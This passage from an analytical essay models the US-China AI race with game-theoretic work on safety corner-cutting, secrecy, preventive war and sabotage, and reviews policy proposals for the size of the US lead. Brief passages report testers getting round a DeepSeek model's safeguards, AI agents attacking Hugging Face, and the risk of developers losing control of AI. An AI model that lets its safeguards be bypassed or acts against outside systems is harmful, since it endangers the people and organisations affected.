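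An AI lead could still decide smaller conflicts. Fearon thinks AI could improve the targeting of conventional weapons enough to help a state seize territory that its rival would not risk nuclear war to defend. In his example, China gets the advantage first and uses it to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Such a war could escalate, so the conventional balance still matters even with a secure deterrent.

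Nuclear deterrence does not prevent AI accidents. An American company that loses control of a powerful AI has not attacked anyone, and no threat of retaliation would have made the system safer. So the time a lead gives developers for safety work is just as valuable if Fearon is right.

Believing his argument might even make developers more careful. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, argues that the first state to get AGI would gain so much that mutual destruction would no longer deter its rivals. Each side would rather launch an unfinished and unsafe system than let the other go first, since the loser would lose its sovereignty. A government that expected its nuclear weapons to protect its sovereignty would have less reason to launch an unsafe system. In the Armstrong model, this would lower enmity and so make the leader more careful. Companies would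 still compete, though, because they race for customers and investment as well as national power.

The follower's countermeasures carry their own accident risks. Fearon mentions that a state worried about hacking could program missiles before launch so that they needed no further contact, and admits that this would be dangerous. Nobody could redirect or disarm the missiles if the launch was a mistake. Nuclear devices hidden in another country could fall into the wrong hands. A wider US lead would give China more reason to adopt such measures, and so could make accidental nuclear war more likely even if the United States never gained a usable first strike.

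## Does not knowing the size of the lead make the race safer?

In most of the race models discussed so far, each side knows exactly how far ahead or behind it is, but real governments have to guess. When Armstrong and colleagues varied what the teams in their AI race model know, they found that the race was safest when no team knew anything about its own or its rivals' capabilities. In models of ordinary arms races, by contrast, better information about a rival usually reduces the risk of war.

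### Three levels of knowledge

As before, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and its capability is equally likely to take any value from zero to a maximum, µ. With two teams and enmity e, the three cases work as follows.

1. **Nobody knows any team's capability, including its own.** Both teams choose the same safety level, s, so each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s, so the gain is ε × es/µ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/2. The two balance when s = µ/(2e).
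2. **Each team knows only its own capability, x.** A strong team expects to win and can afford to be careful, while a weak team can win only by taking risks. The equilibrium safety level is x/(1 + e).
3. **Each team knows both capabilities.** The leader chooses Δ/e, as in the earlier derivation, where Δ is the gap between the teams.

Safety can't exceed 1 in any of these cases. Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster.

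| What the teams know | Risk when µ is low | Risk when µ is high |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(2e) | 0, from µ = 2e |
| Own capability | 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e)) | (1 + e)²/(3µ²), from µ = 1 + e |
| Both capabilities | 1 − µ/(3e) | e/µ − e²/(3µ²), from µ = e |

Two examples show that the order of the last two cases can change.

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, µ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
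| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Own capability | 33% | 82% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 73% |

In the first example, skill matters a lot compared with corner-cutting. If teams know only their own capability, the risk is high only when both are weak, because otherwise the winner is strong. If they know both capabilities, the risk is high whenever the two are close, even if both teams are strong. As µ grows, the chance that both are weak shrinks much faster than the chance that they are close. With µ at 10 and enmity still at 1, the risk is 1.3% when teams know only their own capability and 9.7% when they know both.

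In the second example, corner-cutting matters more than skill. A team that knows only its own capability has to allow for a rival just behind it, so even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only 0.27. If the teams know both capabilities, a leader that sees a wide gap can be much more careful, and the winner's average safety level rises from 0.18 to 0.27.

When µ is at least 1 + e, where e is enmity, knowing both capabilities is more dangerous if µ exceeds ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e). With enmity at 0.5, that threshold is about 1.67.

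The safest case assumes that a team doesn't know its own ability, though teams usually have some idea of it. Armstrong and colleagues argue that the assumption fits AI because researchers know what resources they have but not how hard advanced AI will be to build or which approach will work. That was a fair description in 2013. It is less accurate now that developers can test their models every few weeks, although nobody knows how far those models are from AGI.

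### When the better competitor can lose

Luck plays no part in the Armstrong model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the rest of the model but makes the result of the race uncertain. A side's odds of winning are exp(m × d), where d is its lead in score and m is decisiveness. If m is zero, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 5 and an 88% chance when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

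The effect is easiest to see when both sides know they are level. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a side's chance of winning by ε × m/4, and winning is worth e × s more than losing. The cut itself lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, as before. The equilibrium safety level is therefore 2/(m × e), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity (e) at 0.9, level rivals take every precaution if m is 2.2 or less. Their safety falls to 0.44 when m is 5 and to 0.22 when m is 10. In the Armstrong model, level rivals have a safety level of zero.

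If both sides learn that the gap between them is wide, they compete less, but if they learn that it is narrow, they cut corners to win. In the main example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, where enmity is 0.9 and µ is 1.44, knowing both capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when m is above 6, and safer when m is below 6. Knowing nothing is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

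The order changes because rivals respond differently to luck in the two cases. As decisiveness falls and luck matters more, cutting corners gains less, and rivals who know they are close in capability become more careful quickly. Rivals who know only their own capability do so more slowly, because they don't know whether the other side is close. More luck also means that the weaker and less careful side wins more often.

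The gap between the two cases may never be very large in this example. When m is infinite, the 2013 formulas apply and give a risk of about 49% in both cases, compared with 20% if the teams know nothing. So for these values, knowing both capabilities is clearly worse only when decisiveness is high but some luck remains. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose the values for illustration, so the cutoff of 6 is not an estimate for AI.

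The model also allows the loser to affect safety, for instance because both sides run dangerous tests along the way. Suppose the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, and the teams know nothing. Each side then benefits less from its own caution. With enmity at 0.9, µ at 1.44 and m infinite, safety falls from 0.8 to 0.44, which raises the risk from 20% to 56%. Ignorance therefore protects much less if a careless follower can do as much harm as the leader.

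### How decisive is the AI race?

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low when researchers still have to search for an idea that works. By that standard, the AI race is fairly decisive if adding computing power to known methods is enough to reach AGI. If AGI needs a new discovery, the race is less decisive, because a follower could make that discovery first.

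The value of m also depends on how long full precautions would take, since that sets the model's unit of capability. In Gan's race between AI labs, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by about 1.08. If full precautions take 20 months, m is about 1.5, and evenly matched rivals in the Emery-Xu model would adopt all of them. If full precautions take 80 months, m is about 6. We therefore can't tell which side of the cutoff the AI race is on without knowing what full precautions would involve.

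The first atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could predict fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. It spent heavily, and later went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to growing certainty. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have encouraged secrecy and speed anyway.

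They also give a historical example for each combination of a wide or narrow gap with public or private knowledge. In their example of a narrow, public gap, the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own four months later. Their example of a wide gap with private knowledge is the missile race of the same period. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, perhaps hoping the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four long-range missiles, compared with its own 40.

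The missile case is weaker support than it looks. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after it learned that it was ahead. Ignorance of its lead can't explain that part of the build-up. Missile counts are also a poor measure of how carefully either country developed its missiles.

### Followers who don't know they are behind

Uncertainty can also keep a follower in the race. Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, in *Designing Dynamic Contests* (2019), study competitors who are trying to complete an innovation without knowing whether it is possible. When a rival makes progress, they learn that the project can probably be done, which is a reason to try harder, but also that they are behind, which is a reason to give up. Followers who don't learn of a rival's progress may therefore try harder than those who do.

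*To Fight or to Give Up?* likewise finds that when both players in a contest with a deadline can see the standings in real time, effort collapses quickly once one of them leads.

Both studies are about effort, and a follower that works harder isn't necessarily less careful. But a leader that expects its rival to keep trying has more reason to hurry. If Chinese developers see only the models that American companies release, they may underestimate the gap and compete harder. A release that revealed a much wider gap could discourage them, or it could show them that some new capability is possible and encourage them to pursue it. Bimpikis and colleagues designed their model for contests in which an organiser wants the innovation to succeed, so we can't use it to judge which reaction would make AI development safer.

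### Why secret progress makes restraint harder

The models above treat ignorance as uncertainty about a rival's ability. A government may also be unsure what its rival is doing now, which matters if the two are trying to hold each other to a slower pace. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh describe two firms that can stay safe by advancing no faster than safety research does. They start level, and each could earn more by getting ahead. Each holds back under the threat that if it speeds up, the other will too, and both will then race until a disaster happens.

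That threat works less well if new models stay hidden for a while. Suppose rivals see a new model only after a lag of L, and a firm doing safety research progresses at a fraction g of top speed. A firm that secretly moves at top speed gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival notices. If L is six months and g is a half, the lead is three months of full-speed progress. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap because both firms are moving at top speed.

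Whether the firms can keep to the slower pace depends on how dangerous racing is:

- If the danger is low, the slower pace collapses even if the lag is very short.
- If the danger is high, each firm prefers to stay safe whatever its rival does, so the lag doesn't matter.
- In between, the slower pace lasts only if the lag is below some limit.

The limits depend on how much a firm's profits grow with its own capability (α) and shrink with its rival's (β). The danger counts as low when it is below (1 − g)(α − β) and as high when it is at least (1 − g)α. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

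Suppose, for example, that the danger is constant whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, and that the discount rate is 3. The longest workable lag, calculated from the model in arbitrary units of time, is then 0.09 at a danger of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. When the danger rises by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, the firms can tolerate a lag about seven times as long.

Fudenberg and Koh built the model for companies and say only that it might also apply to the United States and China. Governments care about more than profit, and a race between them might not continue forever once it started. But the basic problem probably still applies, because American companies already keep their best models private for months.

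This result doesn't contradict Armstrong's. Teams in his model choose their level of safety only once, so ignorance can only reduce the temptation to cut corners. In the Fudenberg and Koh model, restraint lasts because each side can see and respond to the other's moves. Not knowing a rival's ability may make a race safer, but a deal to slow down is harder to keep when neither side can see what the other is currently doing.

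### A lead of three months or twelve

Suppose a government thinks its developers are equally likely to be three or 12 months ahead. If full precautions take 20 months, the two possible leads are 0.15 and 0.6 in the Armstrong model's units. With enmity at 0.8 and both sides knowing the gap, the risk of disaster in the model would be 81% with the shorter lead and 25% with the longer one.

The next table uses the Emery-Xu model instead, with m set to 5 in every column but the last. It shows the risk of disaster, calculated for this example, depending on which sides know the true lead. A side that doesn't know treats the two possible leads as equally likely.

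| Who knows the lead | Lead is 3 months | Lead is 12 months | Average | Average if m is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 48% | 27% | 38% | 55% |
| Only the leader | 49% | 26% | 37% | 56% |
| Only the follower | 36% | 34% | 35% | 54% |
| Neither side | 33% | 22% | 27% | 46% |

If only the leader is unsure of the size of its lead, it chooses a safety level of 0.72. If it knew the lead was three months, it would choose 0.56, raising the risk from 36% to 48%. If it knew the lead was 12 months, it would choose 0.84, lowering the risk from 34% to 27%. These effects nearly cancel out, so on average the leader's ignorance makes the race only slightly safer.

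The benefit is much larger if neither side knows the size of the lead. Each side is then unsure whether a small cut in safety would change the result, much as it would be in a less decisive race. The follower's safety level rises to 0.58, from about 0.45 when both sides know the lead.

The United States and China are probably somewhere between the second row and the fourth. Published tests disagree enough to leave both governments unsure of the size of the lead. Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from two to eight months behind. But American companies also know what they haven't released, and the United States can download and test most of China's best models. The less China knows compared with the United States, the closer the situation is to the second row, where not knowing the size of the lead makes almost no difference.

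Even the smaller benefits depend on the government weighing both possibilities properly. Officials often plan for the worst case instead. If both sides acted as though the lead were three months whatever its true size, the risk with a 12-month lead would be 45% instead of 22%. The average risk would be 47%, higher than if both sides knew the lead's true size.

The United States was in a similar position during the Second World War, when it didn't know how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein had urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility seriously. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him as later saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. But they note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, so fear of a German bomb can't have been the only reason for its haste.

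## Does misjudging the lead make an attack more likely?

The Allies also attacked the German bomb programme. British commandos tried to strike the Norsk Hydro heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942, and after that raid failed, the Allies attacked the plant several more times. By then Germany had decided against a large effort to build a bomb, so the programme was much further from success than the Allies feared. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons.

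The Allies were already at war with Germany, so a mistaken raid did them little harm. Researchers have used two models to examine whether similar mistakes in peacetime could start a war.

### When a rival can arm in secret

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, begin with the commitment problem, in which a state attacks because it can't trust a rival that is about to become stronger. They point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in arms, though theorists had often treated these shifts as something that just happens, like economic growth. If the rival's decision is fully visible, the first state can deter it by threatening to attack, and peace prevails. War becomes possible when the rival can hide its investment and surprise the first state with the result.

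A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. A target can arm, but loses 1 by doing so. If it succeeds, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10. The rival can prevent this by attacking in time, in which case the rival loses 4 and the target loses 20.

1. If the rival is sure to see the target arming, it will attack, because 4 is less than 10. The target would lose 20, so it doesn't arm.
2. Now suppose the rival has only a 20% chance of finding proof. If it attacked only with proof, arming would be a good bet for the target. An 80% chance of gaining 10 outweighs a 20% chance of losing 20, even after the cost of arming.
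3. The rival knows this, so it can't relax just because it has found nothing. But if it always attacked, the target would never arm, and the attacks would be pointless.
4. In equilibrium, both sides therefore act unpredictably. The target arms about 45% of the time, and a rival that finds no proof attacks 75% of the time.

When the rival finds no proof, there is a 40% chance that the target is arming, so 60% of the attacks made without proof hit a target that is not arming. If an attack cost the rival only 2, it would be willing to attack at a 20% chance, and 80% of these attacks would hit a target that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro also conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to wage it against countries that aren't arming.

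Better intelligence helps, but most of the benefit comes near a threshold.

| Chance of finding proof if the target arms | Chance of attack when there is no proof |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 30% or more | 0% |

At 30%, arming no longer pays, so a rival that finds nothing can conclude that there is nothing to find.

### When silence counts as evidence

Debs and Monteiro explain why a state might attack without proof. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe ask when it would do so. Their model follows a nuclear programme through two stages, the first of which includes, for example, a country still building the reactor it needs. In each period the programme may advance, and an observing state may or may not learn which stage it has reached.

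The observer attacks if it learns the programme is in the second stage, and can safely wait if it learns the programme is still in the first. When it doesn't know the stage, waiting postpones the losses of war and may bring reassuring news, but the programme might succeed in the meantime. After long enough without news, the observer may decide the risk is too high and attack without knowing the stage.

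Suppose a programme has a 10% chance of completing the first stage each year and a 20% chance of completing the second. After one year, there is a 90% chance that it is still in the first stage, an 8% chance that it is in the second (10% × 80%), and a 2% chance that it has a bomb, which the model assumes everyone would know about. If nobody has seen a bomb, the chance that the programme is in the second stage is 8 out of 98, or about 8%. The next table continues the calculation with Bas and Coe's formula and adds a programme with the two chances swapped.

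| Years without news | Slow first stage, faster second | Fast first stage, slower second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 18% |
| 5 | 26% | 59% |
| 10 | 36% | 80% |
| Upper limit | 44% | 100% |

Suspicion of the first programme levels off because a programme that had reached the second stage long ago would probably have produced a bomb by now. A government willing to attack at 30% suspicion would attack after seven silent years, with a 69% chance that the programme was still in the first stage. Bas and Coe call an attack on a programme still in that stage a mistaken war.

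Better monitoring makes long silences rarer. If the yearly chance of news rises from 10% to 30%, the chance of hearing nothing for seven years falls from 48% to 8%. Bas and Coe find that better monitoring generally makes the observer more patient and mistaken war less likely. In some cases, better monitoring also makes a bomb more likely, because a patient observer gives the programme more time.

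Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* also describes a comparison of the model with the historical record. A nuclear programme counted as near success if the earliest likely completion date in an intelligence estimate was no more than four years away. Preventive attacks occurred in about 6% of the peacetime cases in which success seemed near and 1.9% of the others. Governments were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near. The estimated time to completion is therefore a better guide to the risk of attack than the existence of a programme, although even programmes that seemed close usually escaped attack.

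The evidence has two weaknesses. Bas and Coe relied mostly on American estimates, even where the likely attacker was another country. Also, a government that already wants to attack may encourage its analysts to conclude that a programme is close to succeeding, so the wish to attack may partly explain the estimate.

### What would a government watch for in AI?

Outsiders can see some signs of AI progress, such as chip purchases, data-centre construction and electricity use, but not the most important ones. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, notes that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, because progress consists largely of data, private code and work on private computing clusters. A government trying to judge how close its rival was to AGI would have to rely on indirect signs, all of which could have harmless explanations.

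| Sign | Alarming explanation | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A developer stops releasing models | It is hiding a breakthrough | It is testing for safety, or a training run failed |
| A data centre uses far more power | A decisive training run has begun | The company has more customers |
| Researchers stop publishing | The work has become a state secret | The company is protecting its methods from competitors |
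| An executive says AGI is near | It is true | The company wants investors |

A safety measure could therefore cause a false alarm. When OpenAI stopped most work on its most capable models in September 2026, it announced the pause and gave its reasons. A Chinese official who didn't believe the announcement would have seen a leading American developer go quiet. The longer such a pause lasted, the more suspicious the silence would seem, even if the developer was making no progress.

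AI also lacks the visible finish that limits suspicion in the Bas and Coe model. A country's first nuclear test usually shows everyone that it has a bomb, but a company could have AGI without outsiders knowing, and might not be sure itself. If nobody could see the first programme in the table finish, the chance that it had passed the first stage would be 41% after five years without news and 65% after ten, and would keep rising toward 100%. For AI, these periods would probably be months rather than years.

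Making AI progress visible would reduce false alarms, but might not bring the peace that Debs and Monteiro describe. In their model, visible arming doesn't lead to war because the state that is arming stops when threatened with attack. American AI progress comes mainly from companies competing for customers, and Washington would find it hard to stop them even if it wanted to. A Chinese threat to bomb American data centres would also be hard to believe, because the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Better information might therefore only show China that it is falling behind.

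Misjudgment is more likely to lead to sabotage than to war. An attack is worthwhile only if the attacker's suspicion, expressed as a probability, is at least the loss the attacker would suffer by attacking divided by the loss the attack would prevent. An open attack that caused the attacker a loss of 12 and prevented a loss of 10 would not be worthwhile however strong the suspicion. Covert sabotage that caused the attacker a loss of 0.2 and prevented a loss of 2 would be worth trying on a suspicion of 10%.

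### Is the long wait for AGI the main danger?

Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from the uncertain period before AGI arrives, which she expects to last 15 to 30 years. In that period, governments would know little about each other's capabilities, intentions or red lines, and would tend to assume the worst. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks a faster race could be safer if governments could see enough of each other's progress to form stable expectations. Test results, records of computing power and measurements of energy use might be enough for this, and no one would have to publish a model's code.

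She also expects AGI to help in a crisis by simulating how a blockade or sanctions might lead to escalation. If rivals used similar simulations, they might come to agree on the likely consequences of a move. This would work only if each side trusted the results, which seems doubtful when one side has much better AI than the other.

Kreps's proposal combines speed with openness, but the Bas and Coe model supports only openness. A programme that advances much faster generally makes the observer less willing to wait, which raises the chances of war and of mistaken war. A small increase in speed can have the opposite effect, because it doesn't change when the observer would attack and makes the programme more likely to finish first. Openness generally lowers the chance of mistaken war, but competition might make it harder to achieve, as the editors of the collection point out. Kreps herself describes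 a prisoner's dilemma in which a country that reveals its progress loses ground to one that doesn't. A fast, secret race seems more likely than the fast, open one she recommends, and it would combine the risks of speed with those of secrecy.

Mueller's chapter in the same collection starts from what leaders believe. He argues that the AI race can cause a war only if it gives a government a motive to use force and the government then decides that force is a good idea despite the risks. Much of the debate concerns only the motive. Mueller thinks deterrence usually stops governments at the second step, since rivalry between states is common but war is rare. In his view, leaders tend to avoid knowingly taking large risks, so a less predictable world need not be much more violent.

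The word "knowingly" makes this less reassuring, because an official who wrongly believes that sabotage will stay secret may take a large risk while thinking it is small. Mueller agrees that limited or deniable attacks will be harder to deter than a major war. He recommends getting better at tracing such attacks, and advises a leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential when its rival is already nervous. But he admits that the US government has little influence over companies that exaggerate to attract investment.

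Doubt can also make an attack less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that standard models of preventive war predict too many wars because they assume states know how power will shift. Real governments estimate this from past and present capabilities and revise their estimates as they learn more. The paper still finds that commitment problems can cause war, but less often than those models predict.

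The value of waiting for information helps to explain this. In the earlier example, an attack brings a loss of 4 but prevents a loss of 10 if the rival is arming. If the attacker is 50% sure that its rival is arming, attacking now is worth 1 on average. If the attacker could wait, learn the truth and still prevent 8 of the 10, waiting would be worth 2, because the attacker would strike only if its rival was arming. If a delayed attack could prevent only 4, waiting would be worth nothing, and attacking now would be better. With these numbers, the attacker should wait if a later attack would be at least 60% as effective as one now.

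Doubt about whether the attack would work also encourages restraint, as in the earlier formula for preventive war. In this example, a 50% chance of failure would double the level of suspicion needed to justify an attack, from 40% to 80%. Uncertainty is therefore most dangerous when a government suspects its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, believes an attack would work, and thinks it has little time left. Slow, visible progress would make a government less likely to think time is short.

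### Two mistaken estimates

The United States twice badly misjudged a rival's weapons. It responded to the first misjudgment mainly by building missiles, and to the second by going to war.

| Case | What US intelligence estimated | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet long-range missiles | In 1958, perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962 | About four in September 1961 |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | In 2002, restarted, with a bomb likely in 2007–2009 | Ended in 1991 and not restarted |
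| Iraq's chemical weapons | In 2002, 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent | No stockpile, only some old munitions |

The "missile gap" scare followed the first Soviet satellite launch in 1957. By August 1960, American agencies disagreed about how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would have in mid-1961. The Army and Navy predicted 50, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. Satellite photographs then replaced much of the guesswork, and in September 1961 a new estimate was 10 to 25 launchers, which was still too high.

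The false estimates sped up American weapons programmes early in the build-up. After the satellite launch, the United States also offered medium-range missiles to its European allies, and it put some in Italy and Turkey. But the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union, even though it thought it was falling behind and couldn't see what its rival was building. The Soviet Union already had nuclear bombs and aircraft to deliver them, so a preventive war would have been extremely destructive. The case supports the view that, between nuclear powers, an imagined lead is more likely to cause an arms race than an attack.

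Correcting the mistake also carried a risk. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. Khrushchev then knew that his bluff had failed, and many historians think this contributed to his decision to put missiles in Cuba the next year. He also resented the American missiles in Turkey. If the United States revealed that its AI lead was much larger than China thought, Chinese leaders might similarly look for a quick way to make up the difference.

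The comparison with AI is imperfect because satellites can count missile launchers but can't show what a model is able to do. Missile estimates also stayed roughly valid for months, while a new model can change the AI gap in a day. But the United States can test China's open-weight models, so it is unlikely to be as wrong about them as it was about Soviet missiles, and errors are more likely to involve unreleased models.

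Debs and Monteiro use the 2003 invasion of Iraq to illustrate their theory. The United States expected to win easily, and it attacked a country that was not building nuclear weapons on the basis of ambiguous evidence. The case fits the Bas and Coe model less well, because American analysts thought Iraq was probably five to seven years from a bomb, which is outside the four-year limit for a programme near success. But they also said Iraq could have one within a year if it got the nuclear material from abroad, and President George W. Bush emphasised this shorter period in public.

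The lack of information did raise American suspicion, as Bas and Coe describe. UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and for almost four years American agencies had little reliable information from inside the country. The inspectors returned in November 2002. By 7 March 2003, they had carried out 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had revived its weapons programme. In the model, such a report would reset the observer's suspicion to zero, but the United States invaded less than two weeks later.

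The model assumes that the observer believes the news it gets. But American officials expected Iraq to deceive the inspectors, so a clean report did little to reassure them. Saddam Hussein had also left some doubt about his weapons, partly to deter Iran. If Chinese inspectors found nothing alarming at an American laboratory, their report might likewise do little to reassure a government that suspected a second, hidden one.

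Iraq is a poor guide to whether the United States and China would go to war over AI. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and a weak army, and the United States had other reasons to want Saddam gone, including a policy since 1998 of seeking his removal. American leaders also badly misjudged how much harm the war would do. Almost 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis died in it. Neither Washington nor Beijing could expect a war with the other to do little harm to its own country. Either could more easily underestimate that harm when considering a cyberattack on a laboratory, because it might expect nobody to trace the attack.

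## Is a moderate US lead safer than a narrow or a wide one?

Policy proposals from 2025 and 2026 differ on how far ahead the United States should aim to be. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that evenly matched countries should race less. Two proposals from RAND researchers depend less on the size of the lead. One would prepare the United States to withstand a disaster however the race goes, and the other would have both governments promise restraint. Each proposal addresses some dangers better than others, so comparing lead sizes requires adding up the dangers at each size.

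### A lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic compares two futures for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and disrupted distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that a close race would rush companies and make governments reluctant to regulate AI for fear of falling behind.

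It also matters who is ahead. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Teams in the Armstrong model differ only in capability, so it leaves out such differences in safety practice. If Chinese developers really are less careful, that is a reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but a wider American lead would not make those developers more careful.

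Anthropic also expects China to cooperate more on safety if the United States is far ahead, because Washington would have more leverage. Gan's pause model suggests that a large lead would instead make cooperation less likely, because a follower that expects less control over the outcome has more reason to cheat.

The main weakness of Anthropic's case is that it doesn't discuss what China might do while the lead grows. Anthropic says an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression, and it might well deter an invasion of Taiwan. But a growing advantage strengthens the motive for a preventive attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any bid for sole dominance.

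In Anthropic's preferred future, the US lead is still growing in 2028. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures suggest that the plan could work, but a Chinese official would also see from them that Huawei's output is projected to halve relative to Nvidia's in one year.

The plan would also leave American companies racing each other, since several of them share the frontier in Anthropic's preferred future.

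### A truce between equals

*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) responds to calls for a faster race after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the rival ten miles away, may be right to run. If both runners are at the starting line, they would do better to call off the race, because either could easily lose.

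Suppose winning the race is worth 1, calling it off is worth 0, and losing is worth −L. A country then prefers a truce if its chance of winning is below L/(1 + L). If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 75%. With the odds from Gan's race between AI labs, a country eight months ahead of a single rival would have a 65% chance of winning, and it would reach 75% at about 14 months. With these invented stakes, the US would prefer a truce at its present lead, but not at most of the leads in Anthropic's target range.

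A truce between level rivals is difficult because, as in Gan's pause model, a country that secretly breaks it takes the lead at once. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory in which each country has an equal share of profits and control. Inspectors would need to check only the most advanced models, which require computing clusters too large to hide easily. They cite the New START nuclear treaty as a precedent, but acknowledge that its inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. A joint laboratory also seems a long way off while Washington is restricting Chinese companies' access to American chips.

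Their second argument for racing less when level is that AI may have *momentum*, meaning each step ahead is worth more than the one before. In their example, AI that is 5% better than a rival's brings a gain of about 5%, while AI that is 10% better brings 20%. The second five points are worth three times as much as the first five, so countries that are level gain least from racing.

Models with a finish line give the opposite result. In the Emery-Xu model with decisiveness set to 5, a country that improves its score by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by 12 percentage points if it was level, but by only four if it was already 0.4 ahead.

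The disagreement is therefore about whether the AI race has a finish line. Anthropic says it doesn't and calls it an ongoing contest for advantage. But if Anthropic is right and AI has momentum, a country far ahead would have more reason to speed up with every month it gained, so a wide lead might not make it more careful.

Unequal stakes can also start a race. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give their two countries identical payoffs and chances, and suggest studying unequal payoffs in later work. To extend their game this way, suppose that if either country speeds up, each loses 3 units of payoff from the added danger. Suppose also that a country speeding up alone raises its chance of being first by 20 percentage points. That country gains only if being first is worth over 15 units more to it than being second.

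One country that badly wants to be first is enough to start the race. Suppose instead that the difference is worth 20 to the United States and 10 to China. The United States speeds up. China would have held back if the United States had, but it now suffers the shared loss whatever it does, so it speeds up too.

### Preparing for disaster whatever the lead

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) likewise treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive AI strategy.

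This approach is attractive because nobody needs to know the size of the lead. A government that relies on being 12 months ahead could learn too late that it was wrong, while protected data centres and power supplies are useful whatever the lead. Resilience might also make developers more careful if it convinced the government that it could survive coming second. In the Armstrong model, lowering enmity from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to 20% at a lead of 0.4.

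However, dispersing data centres does not stop a developer from releasing an unsafe model or losing control of one, so the Rideout strategy deals with attacks more directly than with accidents.

### Restraint on both sides

Mazarr calls his combination of resilience and mutual promises not to attack "Resilient Equilibrium". Under it, the United States would avoid falling decisively behind but wouldn't need a wide lead. It would also use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that China did not expect to be subjugated, and would work with China on shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to design biological weapons.

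His case is strongest if progress is as gradual and uneven as he expects, so that the main danger is a series of separate incidents. In February 2026, he wrote that the first might come within several months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July, which fits his forecast. A writer in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, also argued that no single AI threshold gives a country a decisive or permanent advantage, and criticised American policy for relying on denial and containment.

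The most serious objection is that progress may suddenly speed up. IAPS lays out the argument that a small lead could quickly become decisive once a developer automates AI research. An eight-month lead might then go from moderate in January to overwhelming by December, so China could hardly rely on a US promise of restraint made in January.

### Adding up the dangers

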